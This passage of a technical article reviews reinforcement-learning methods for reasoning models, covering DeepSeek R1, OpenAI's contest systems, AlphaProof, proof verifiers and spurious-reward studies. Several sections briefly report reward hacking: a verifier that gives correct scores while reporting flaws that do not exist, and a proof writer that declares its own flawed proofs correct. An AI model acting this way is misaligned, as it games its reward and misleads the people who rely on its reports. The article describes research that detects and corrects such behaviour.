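The reward also required reliable checkers, and according to the *Nature* supplement, R1-Zero's success depended heavily on the reward's reliability. Open-ended writing has no comparable check, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. For 7,655 programming problems, the original tests were not public, so DeepSeek used an earlier model to write programs that generated new tests. DeepSeek discarded tests that gave wrong results on known correct solutions, then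 selected those that exposed faulty solutions.

### What R1 added

R1-Zero was good at mathematics but awkward to use. It mixed Chinese and English, its reasoning was hard to read, and it had little training in other kinds of writing. DeepSeek addressed this in several stages:

- **Cold start.** DeepSeek collected thousands of readable solutions to train the model before reinforcement learning. It took correct answers from R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, used a language model to rewrite more, and had people check the results.
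- **First reinforcement stage.** The model again earned rewards for correct answers, together with a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in its chain of thought that were in the target language.
- **More fine-tuning.** DeepSeek trained on about 800,000 examples, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning problems and the rest tasks such as writing and translation.
- **Second reinforcement stage.** DeepSeek combined the rule-based rewards with learned judges of helpfulness and safety. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

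In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the output's language consistent and left mathematics scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek retained the reward because people found the output easier to read. DeepSeek also said that the cold-start data was mainly meant to improve the product, and that R1's vivid, first-person reasoning largely reflects the company's engineering.

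The results show where the extra stages helped. V3 is DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, built from the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
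| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (win rate on open-ended requests) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The AIME has 30 problems a year across two exams, so R1's lead over R1-Zero there is about half a problem, and R1-Zero did better on the Chinese olympiad and on science. In math and science, the simple reward had already produced nearly all of the gain. In programming, however, R1's additional data and training raised its Codeforces rating by almost 600 points. R1-Zero was also much worse than the ordinary chat model at following instructions. The evidence for a simple method is therefore strongest for problems with short answers that a program can check, and weaker for a model that people would want to use.

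### Distillation at a smaller scale

DeepSeek also compared two ways of improving Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. When trained instead on the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1, without reinforcement learning, it scored 72.6%. The version trained on these examples also scored higher in science and programming.

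Distillation still depended on outcome rewards, because the reasoning examples came from a larger model that had learned through them. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that advancing beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A team with access only to the 32-billion-parameter model could easily have underestimated direct reinforcement learning, because that model's result of 47.0% gave little indication that nearly the same training would take a larger model to 77.9%.

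## Contests: specialised systems against general reasoning models

DeepSeek gave up on step scoring and tree search but published no scores for those attempts. Contests allow a more direct comparison, because a specialised system and a general reasoning model can try the same problems. Companies mostly use two contests for school students: the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), for programming, and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

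### o1-ioi and o3

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 IOI and described it in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). Contestants have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs per problem. Each problem has several subtasks that earn points separately. OpenAI first gave o1 more reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, then built a procedure around it:

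1. **Split.** OpenAI made a separate version of each problem for every subtask, leaving out information about the others.
2. **Sample.** The model wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask.
3. **Cluster.** The model also wrote code to produce 256 random test inputs and to check that they were valid. Programs that gave the same outputs on every input went into the same cluster.
4. **Rerank.** A learned scoring function rated the programs, with penalties for failing tests. OpenAI tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
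5. **Submit.** The system submitted the best program from the best cluster, rotating through the subtasks from the hardest down and dropping each one once it was solved.

The system scored 213 out of 600 points, in the 49th percentile. Fifty programs picked at random would have averaged 156, so the selection procedure added about 57 points. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem with no selection, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Contestants keep their best result on each subtask, so with that many submissions the contest's grader selects the best programs. The model could already write gold-medal programs, but the selection procedure picked too few of them.

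OpenAI later gave the same six problems to a checkpoint of o3, o1's successor. The model wrote 1,024 programs for each problem from the full problem statement, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. They scored 395.64.

o3 had also learned to check its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs. In one published example, it did this on random strings of up to four letters, which are short enough for a program to try every possibility. o1-ioi's designers had built a similar comparison into their procedure by hand. OpenAI reported that o3's version emerged from reinforcement learning, and concluded that such learned techniques had made the hand-built procedure unnecessary.

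The comparison is seriously confounded because o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi. The version of o3 that took the IOI problems had more recent training data too, and OpenAI tested it after the contest. OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure, or for o1-ioi with o3's simpler one. The results show that a stronger model beat a weaker one that used a hand-built procedure, but the procedure might still have helped o3.

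Codeforces ratings separate some of the effects:

| System | Codeforces rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | |
| o1-ioi, with more training on programming | 1807 | 134 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 285 |
| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 | 122 |
| o3 | 2724 | 510 |

The simplest piece of design, running the public tests before submitting, helped more than twice as much as the rest of the procedure.

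In the blog post *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, former IOI medallist Saengja suggests that o1-ioi already "knew" the solutions and that more reinforcement learning brought them out. This fits the jump in score from 213 to 362.14, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o3's training for outsiders to check the explanation.

o3 also had one important aid, since it could run code. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, tested models of that year without external tools. The best one solved 53% of medium-difficulty contest problems on its first attempt and none of the hard ones. The researchers, who included olympiad medallists, attributed high contest scores largely to precise coding and the use of tools. The loss of the hand-built procedure therefore did not leave o3 to rely on its chain of thought alone.

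### From formal proofs to ordinary language

The IMO has six problems worth seven points each. Solutions need proofs, so a program can't grade them just by checking the final answer. In 2024, Google DeepMind used the formal language Lean so that a computer could check every step of a proof.

Its main system, AlphaProof, combines a language model with a search method based on AlphaZero, the company's program for board games. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. A network with 3 billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, suggests next steps and estimates how much work remains. A tree search tries these steps, and Lean either rejects each one or returns the new state of the proof.

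DeepSeek could not get this kind of search to work on ordinary text. Lean removes two of the obstacles, because it defines what a step is and reliably checks whether a proof is complete. There are still too many possible steps to try, so AlphaProof samples a limited number, with more at important points.

AlphaProof needed many formal problems to train on, but people had written few. Google DeepMind used a language model to translate about 1 million problems written in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Even a bad translation was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The main training run took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days.

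AlphaProof can also train while it works on a problem. It generates easier or more general variants, practises on them and returns to the original. On past IMO problems outside geometry, its success rate depended on how much computation it used for each problem:

- 33.2% with 2 TPU-minutes of search
- 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search
- 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of training on variants

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Together they scored 28 points, one point short of a gold medal, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Experts had to translate the problems into formal language by hand, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

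A year later, the company used a version of Gemini Deep Think, a general reasoning model. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the 4.5-hour limit (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). It solved five of the six problems and earned 35 points, enough for gold. IMO coordinators graded the solutions but did not examine the system that produced them.

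OpenAI also reported 35 points in 2025, with an experimental model that used no tools. The company hired three former medallists to grade the proofs, so The Decoder called this an internal test. OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote in a post that the model had reached this level "not via narrow, task-specific methodology" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*).

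Google's results are the closest to a matched comparison. Its later, more general system scored higher than its earlier one and took hours instead of days. However, the problems were different, and Google had had another year to improve its language models. Deep Think was also partly specialised, since Google trained this version on theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions and tips on approaching IMO problems.

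In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Noam Brown gave a practical reason for preferring general methods. He and Wei had each spent years on AI for the board game Diplomacy, and with general models improving so quickly, building another system for a single task didn't seem the best use of their time. But when the interviewer asked whether informal checking at scale could now match or surpass formal verification, Brown declined to draw that conclusion and said that narrow systems can far surpass general ones in some fields.

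In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) reported perfect scores of 42 with their systems Celia and dots-note-3.0, respectively. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits Xiaohongshu with the first such score. *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives the two companies equal credit and reports that seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks.

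The investor Deedy Das said that four other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, had also scored 42 in his own test. According to Jurnalul's *Premiere mondială* (2026), IMO organisers graded only the two Chinese entries, while AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the models in Das's test. The Chinese companies' statements, as reported in The Straits Times, do not explain how either system works, so the perfect scores add little to the comparison between general and specialised designs.

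### The record of specialised systems

Specialised systems also improved in 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that Seed-Prover, which writes proofs in Lean, solved five of the six problems from that year's IMO. General models from Google and OpenAI also solved five, so the results don't show that ordinary language works better than formal proof. Shao and colleagues credit part of the recent progress in formal provers to reasoning models, whose informal reasoning has become a much better guide to formal proofs.

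AlphaProof also shows that a specialised system can learn most of its skill. People chose Lean and designed the search, but the program found its proof strategies through trial and error on millions of problems. Its scores rose with more computation, as Sutton would expect. It is narrower than Deep Think because it can work only on problems that someone has translated into Lean.

Geometry is the best case for hand-built knowledge. A typical geometry program applies known rules until it finds a proof or runs out of new facts, in which case it adds a point to the diagram and tries again. The original AlphaGeometry used a language model, trained on 100 million synthetic examples, to suggest these points. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with rules of thumb, such as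 adding the point where three or more lines meet.

HAGeo uses no neural network and runs on ordinary processors. It solved 28 of 30 past IMO geometry problems. AlphaGeometry solved 24, one fewer than published, because HAGeo's developers found an error in one of its proofs. Adding points at random was enough to solve 25. AlphaGeometry's developers had compared their model with hand-written rules that solved only 18, which made a neural network look more necessary than it was.

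Wu's method, an older technique, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations and solves them. On its own, it solves 15 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues combined it with AlphaGeometry and solved 27, as reported in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

Human knowledge explains only part of HAGeo's success. Its rule-applying engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's, and the result for random points suggests that much of its performance comes from fast search. AlphaGeometry 2, which has a stronger language model, solved all 30 problems.

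A system's formal language also limits which problems it can attempt. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that AlphaGeometry 2's language covers 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and that the system solved 84% of the full set. It therefore solved about 95% of the problems its language covers, and most of its failures were problems the language could not express.

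Designed rewards can help general language models too, at least small ones. In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models argue separately that a statement was true, false or undecidable from the given facts. Lean checked the proofs for the first two, and each argument earned its own reward. Compared with the strongest alternative for each model, this raised average scores on six logic tests by 6.39% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only 1.83% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Designed rewards may matter less as models grow, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 5.00%.

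### Training a judge for whole proofs

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it had no reliable way to check them. In November 2025 it published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model trained to write proofs in ordinary language. Shao and colleagues point out that a right answer can hide faulty reasoning and that many theorems have no final answer to check.

They began by training a verifier, a language model that reads a whole proof, lists its flaws and gives a score of 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as training examples. The verifier's reward for a score s′, when the mathematicians' score was s, was

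R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This let the verifier give a bad proof the right score while reporting flaws that did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's score to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the meta-verifier itself.

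DeepSeek then used the verifier to train a proof writer. The writer had to assess its own proof as well, because it tended to declare its work correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes. For output in the proper format, its reward was

R = 0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z,

where R_Y is the proof's score and R_Z measures how accurate and well justified the self-assessment is. A worthless proof that the writer honestly marks as 0 can still earn 0.24, but it earns nothing if the writer claims that it is perfect. A proof with minor errors earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment and at most 0.50 with a false claim of perfection.

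As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find. DeepSeek ran the verifier on each new proof many times, used further checks to confirm the flaws it reported, and trained the verifier on the resulting labels. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

For the hardest problems, the finished model starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the 64 best, pairs each with eight of its reviews and writes a revised proof from every pair, which makes 512 new proofs per round. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

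With this procedure, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human scored 90. Mathematicians hired or chosen by DeepSeek graded the proofs, and the model did not compete live.

With this method, DeepSeek partly returned to the learned reward models it had avoided for R1-Zero. It had few alternatives for proofs, and it needed expert labels and a second judge to make the verifier trustworthy. But the verifier scores finished proofs, so unlike a process reward model, it doesn't require anyone to define individual steps.

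### Two views of parallel attempts

Several leading systems now make many attempts at a problem in parallel. Deep Think explores several solutions at once and can combine them. Brown said OpenAI's IMO model also used several agents in parallel, but he declined to give details. It is debatable whether this counts as designed structure or as another general way to use computation.

Making many attempts and keeping the best is arguably a general method, because it requires no knowledge of geometry or programming. It works on the pencil problem as well as on an IMO proof, and it can use more computation when it is available. It is also a form of search, one of Sutton's two general methods. In DeepSeekMath-V2, the same model writes and judges the proofs, and it learned both skills through reinforcement learning. Brown said that OpenAI had used its techniques in other systems or planned to do so.

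People made many of the decisions behind DeepSeekMath-V2's search. DeepSeek's researchers wrote the grading criteria, chose how many proofs to keep and decided when to stop. They added the meta-verifier because they had seen how the first verifier could score well without checking proofs properly. OpenAI's paper described o1-ioi's selection procedure as complex and human-defined, even though, like DeepSeek's, it generated many attempts and ranked them with a learned scoring function. If o1-ioi counts as a designed system, DeepSeekMath-V2's search probably counts as partly designed too.

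One way to separate general methods from task-specific human knowledge is to ask what a team would have to rebuild for a different task. To use o1-ioi's method on legal arguments, a team would have to discard the subtasks, test inputs and submission order, but could keep the repeated sampling and learned scoring. It could also keep DeepSeek's cycle of writing, checking and revising, but would have to change the grading criteria and expert labels. By this measure, repeated attempts are mostly a general method, and much of the remaining human knowledge is in deciding what counts as a good answer.

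Outsiders can't tell how much the gold-medal scores of 2025 depended on parallel attempts, because neither Google's announcement nor Brown's account gives a score without them. DeepSeek published a partial test on 31 problems proposed for the 2024 IMO. The model made 32 separate attempts at each problem, and the proofs it rated highest scored much higher than its average proof. But DeepSeek scored the proofs with the same verifier it had used in training, so some of that advantage may come from the model having learned what the verifier rewards.

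## Random rewards and the "aha moment": early explanations revised

Contest scores measure what a system can do, but they don't explain why its training worked. DeepSeek's partial explanation for R1-Zero was that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect. It cited as evidence that the model's answers grew longer and that the model reconsidered its steps more often. Other researchers soon tested this explanation on models they could run themselves.

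### Reflection before and after training

DeepSeek measured reflection by counting ten words that three experts had chosen: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the count rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages.

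The count is a crude measure because "but" and "however" are common in any prose, and DeepSeek appears to have plotted total occurrences without adjusting for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared R1-Zero with its base model on 500 mathematics problems. Correct answers averaged about 620 characters before training and 4,970 after. Answers eight times as long would contain more of these words even if the model reflected no more often per page. Length alone can't explain why "wait" went from almost never appearing to appearing often. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, close to when use of the word rose sharply, so that change may partly explain the timing.

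Liu and colleagues also looked for reflection in R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, whereas earlier sceptics had examined only other base models. The researchers searched its answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", had GPT-4o-mini read the same answers, and combined the results to reduce false positives. The base model already reflected in a fair number of cases. In one answer it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models tested showed similar behaviour. V3-Base may have learned this from its pretraining text, which, according to the *Nature* supplement, included a significant amount of written-out reasoning.

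Reinforcement learning made reflection more frequent, but it is less clear that reflection improved the answers. Liu and colleagues took each question on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to it, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Reflection could still be useful, because a model may reflect most when an attempt is already going badly. It may also have helped R1-Zero explore during training, which this comparison could not measure. But a "wait" in the text is not good evidence that the model has checked its work properly.

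### Why the answers grew longer

Many people took R1-Zero's longer answers as another sign of better reasoning. Liu and colleagues showed that the training algorithm can also lengthen answers for a reason unrelated to reasoning. They analysed the form of GRPO that DeepSeek had published in 2024 with an earlier model, DeepSeekMath. In that form, answer *i* contributes

(1/|o_i|) Σ_t min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i)

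to the objective, where |o_i| is the number of tokens in the answer and ρ_{i,t} is the new probability of token *t* divided by its old probability. The division by |o_i| spreads an answer's advantage over all its tokens. With the pencil problem's advantages of +1.73 for correct answers and −0.58 for wrong ones, the weight on each token, in thousandths, is:

| | Answer of 1,000 tokens | Answer of 4,000 tokens |
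|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +0.43 |
| Wrong | −0.58 | −0.14 |

Each token in the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the penalty given to each token in the short one. Training therefore suppresses short mistakes more strongly than long ones, so the model's wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

The researchers proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that removes the division by length. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, because that division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each version. Answers grew longer under both while the reward was rising. When the reward began to level off, answers kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers,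 with no loss of accuracy.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias and linked it to training on wrong answers. A model trained on both correct and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct answers. The guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends Dr. GRPO to developers whose models' answers keep getting longer without becoming more accurate.

This bias may or may not have affected R1-Zero. The formula in the *Nature* supplement has no length term. It uses the probability of the whole answer, so each token carries the full advantage regardless of the answer's length. But software does not always match the published formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, whose formula also has no length term, and found that all five divided by length.

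The bias also only partly fits R1-Zero's answers. Correct and wrong answers both became about eight times as long, although the bias should favour shorter correct answers. DeepSeek mentions that the penalty for moving away from the reference model may also matter. PPO usually applies this penalty at every token, which may discourage long answers, while GRPO applies it differently.

Some of the extra length was probably useful. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that long chains of thought are more often correct because they break a problem into smaller steps. Rewarding correct answers would then make answers longer even if the algorithm had no flaw. Both causes could lengthen answers in the same training run.

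### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, mostly from the University of Washington, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward between runs. The model, which is small and specialised in mathematics, scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
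| The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside the required box | 13.8 |

The researchers took the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong and used that answer as the label. These answers were often close to the correct ones, so the model could earn a reward for mostly sound reasoning. That may explain why training on wrong labels helped, but it can't explain why assigning rewards by coin toss also did. Even when only one answer in a thousand earned a random reward, the model eventually improved by a similar amount.

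Meta's Llama models and AI2's OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed flat or got worse with random or wrong rewards, and OLMo improved significantly only with correct ones. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage for Qwen on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct rewards added 15.3.

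Part of the gain on MATH-500 came from a low starting score. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% when they wrapped each problem in Qwen's chat template and 69.0% when they gave it the problem alone. Random rewards brought the model to about 71%, so removing the template would have achieved nearly as much without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post from the random-reward team, reports that a meaningless prompt raised the score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reported gains from reinforcement learning, including these, depend on understated baseline scores. They say training should at least beat a standard prompt, which requires no training.

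These findings mean that a higher score on an old benchmark is weak evidence for a new training method, especially if researchers tested it only on Qwen. The evidence for many methods published in early 2025 had this weakness. The findings don't imply that R1-Zero's gains were also spurious, since DeepSeek used a different and much larger model, and R1's ability carried over to the 2025 AIME.

### Habits, clipping and leaked problems

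Shao and colleagues first looked for a behavior that the training might be bringing out. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, though it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. These answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. (A table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) After training with random rewards, the model used code in as many as 95.6% of its answers. Averaged over the rewards, problems on which it switched from ordinary language to code accounted for 58.3% of the gain.

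The researchers then encouraged code directly by making every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", and the model's score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was also less accurate when it used code, and nearly all of its improvement came from using code less.

When the researchers withheld the reward from answers that contained Python, rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B for using the required box no longer helped. But rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller one on harder tests. The model may have picked up other useful habits, such as repeating itself less. In another case that code can't explain, *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic problem, although it almost never wrote code.

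A habit can explain what improved, but not how random rewards could strengthen it. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so when rewards are random, the expected advantage is zero for good and bad answers alike. Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can move in one round.

Suppose the clipping limit ε is 0.2. If a token starts with a probability of 0.1, updates stop pushing it up once it reaches 0.12. A token that starts at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops it from rising. Over many random updates, tokens that were already likely tend to become more likely. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these included the openings of its Python solutions.

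The team tested this by removing clipping in three ways. None of these runs reproduced the steady improvement within 650 steps, though performance sometimes rose or fell by chance in runs with other random seeds. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work, but Shao and colleagues named clipping as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

Others doubt that clipping is enough. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) holds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a related view that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a useful signal and that the model's prior strength matters instead. The review cites gains on models outside the Qwen family as support.

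Qwen may instead have already seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and correctly answered 53.6% from the partial text. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems newer than the model, Qwen completed none word for word.

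Random rewards helped roughly where problems had leaked. Qwen could complete 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, where those rewards helped, and none from the 2025 AIME, where they did little. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers concluded that the main cause was leaked problems, not general mathematical strength. But long sums with decimal answers are too narrow a test to rule out general mathematical strength as the main cause, since a habit that helps with competition problems may have no use there.

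In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for signs of this recall. They tracked perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text, while training models on incorrect rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the full text of problems and answers. Llama and OLMo became worse at both.

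Next, they copied internal activity from the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the trained model's accuracy. It worked well up to layer 20 and failed abruptly at layer 21. They concluded that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of a memorised answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower the model's score on leaked problems by strengthening or weakening particular neurons there. Llama showed no comparable pattern.

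The ability to turn the effect up and down is good evidence that these neurons matter, but weaker evidence that they carry memory. Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include problems it solved through better formatting or more use of code. One of their two benchmarks for studying leaks was MinervaMath, yet in the earlier test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen had completed fewer than 1% of that benchmark's problems from the first 60% of the text. Even on LiveMathBench, the model improved slightly, and on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. The researchers attributed this improvement to formatting and existing abilities.

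*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) replaced the training problems with strings of random tokens, given to OLMo-2 either alone or with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and assigned the rewards at random. After 500 steps, accuracy differed sharply between the two conditions, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Random tokens can't cue recall of any particular problem, so the effect of random rewards must depend partly on what the prompt leads the model to do.

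The explanations based on habits, clipping and leaks are partly compatible. Clipping could strengthen whatever the model already tends to write, which might be Python on one problem and a remembered solution on another. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the question remains open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The review does find agreement that a model's existing tendencies can outweigh the reward, and that almost any reward can look useful on a benchmark older than the model.

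### Training on one problem

Correct rewards can also have a large effect with almost no data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang et al., April 2025) describes training on a single mathematics problem. Shao and colleagues reported that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 26.0 points, about three points less than training on their full dataset did.

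This is possible because the model writes new attempts at every step, and GRPO strengthens whatever the successful ones have in common. A single problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain must come from making better use of what it already knew. As with random rewards, the benefit depends on the model. When Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models, it worked well on the Qwen2.5 family but often didn't improve the others.

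*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better still, and training on a single problem beat training on larger datasets. The problem's content evidently mattered, even though it could not have supplied the knowledge the other subjects required. These results do not settle whether longer training on many problems adds new ability.

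### The speed of the corrections

Outsiders were able to revise these accounts quickly because the models were open. Liu and colleagues published their analysis two months after DeepSeek released R1-Zero, and Wu and colleagues published their test for leaks a month after the random-reward results. Liu's team ran DeepSeek's base model on its own machines, and Yan and colleagues examined a model that the random-reward team had trained. Nobody outside OpenAI could run such tests on o1's base model.

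Finding a replacement that researchers agree on has taken longer. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted both the paper that attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping and the one that attributes it to memorised answers. Most of the experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

Developers can guard against the error without knowing the mechanism. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing a new method on several model families and repeating the training with random rewards as a control. If the score rises almost as much in the control run, the new method's reward probably didn't produce the gain.

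## Does the training add ability or select what was already there?

Random rewards improved some small models by bringing out habits they already had. Rewards for correct answers might do much the same. If a base model can already solve a problem but rarely does, reinforcement learning only has to make the correct solution common. Alternatively, training may lead a model to solutions that the base model would never have written. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers let the base model and the trained model try each problem many times.

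### Why the dispute turns on pass@k

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@k is the average of this chance over all the problems in a test. In practice, researchers sample n attempts at each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include a correct one, which is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is. When k is in the hundreds, a problem that the model rarely solves usually counts as solved, so many researchers treat pass@256 as a measure of the range of problems the model can solve.

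Suppose a test has 100 problems and the base model solves each with probability 0.02. After training, the model solves 60 of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 10 | 18% | 60% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model is 27 times as accurate as the base model. Its lead disappears at 46 attempts, and with 256 it fails to solve about 40 problems that the base model could solve. If training had taught the model to solve problems that were beyond the base model, it could have stayed ahead at any number of attempts.

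Researchers use pass@256 to find out where an ability came from. It is a poor guide to usefulness, because a user who can't check answers has no way to pick out the one correct answer in 256.

### The base model catches up

In April 2025, three months after R1, Yue, Chen and colleagues reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that real models behave much like this example. For mathematics, they mainly compared four base models (Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with versions that another team had trained by GRPO, using rewards for correct answers only. They tested these models on six mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested other models on programming and on mathematics problems with pictures.

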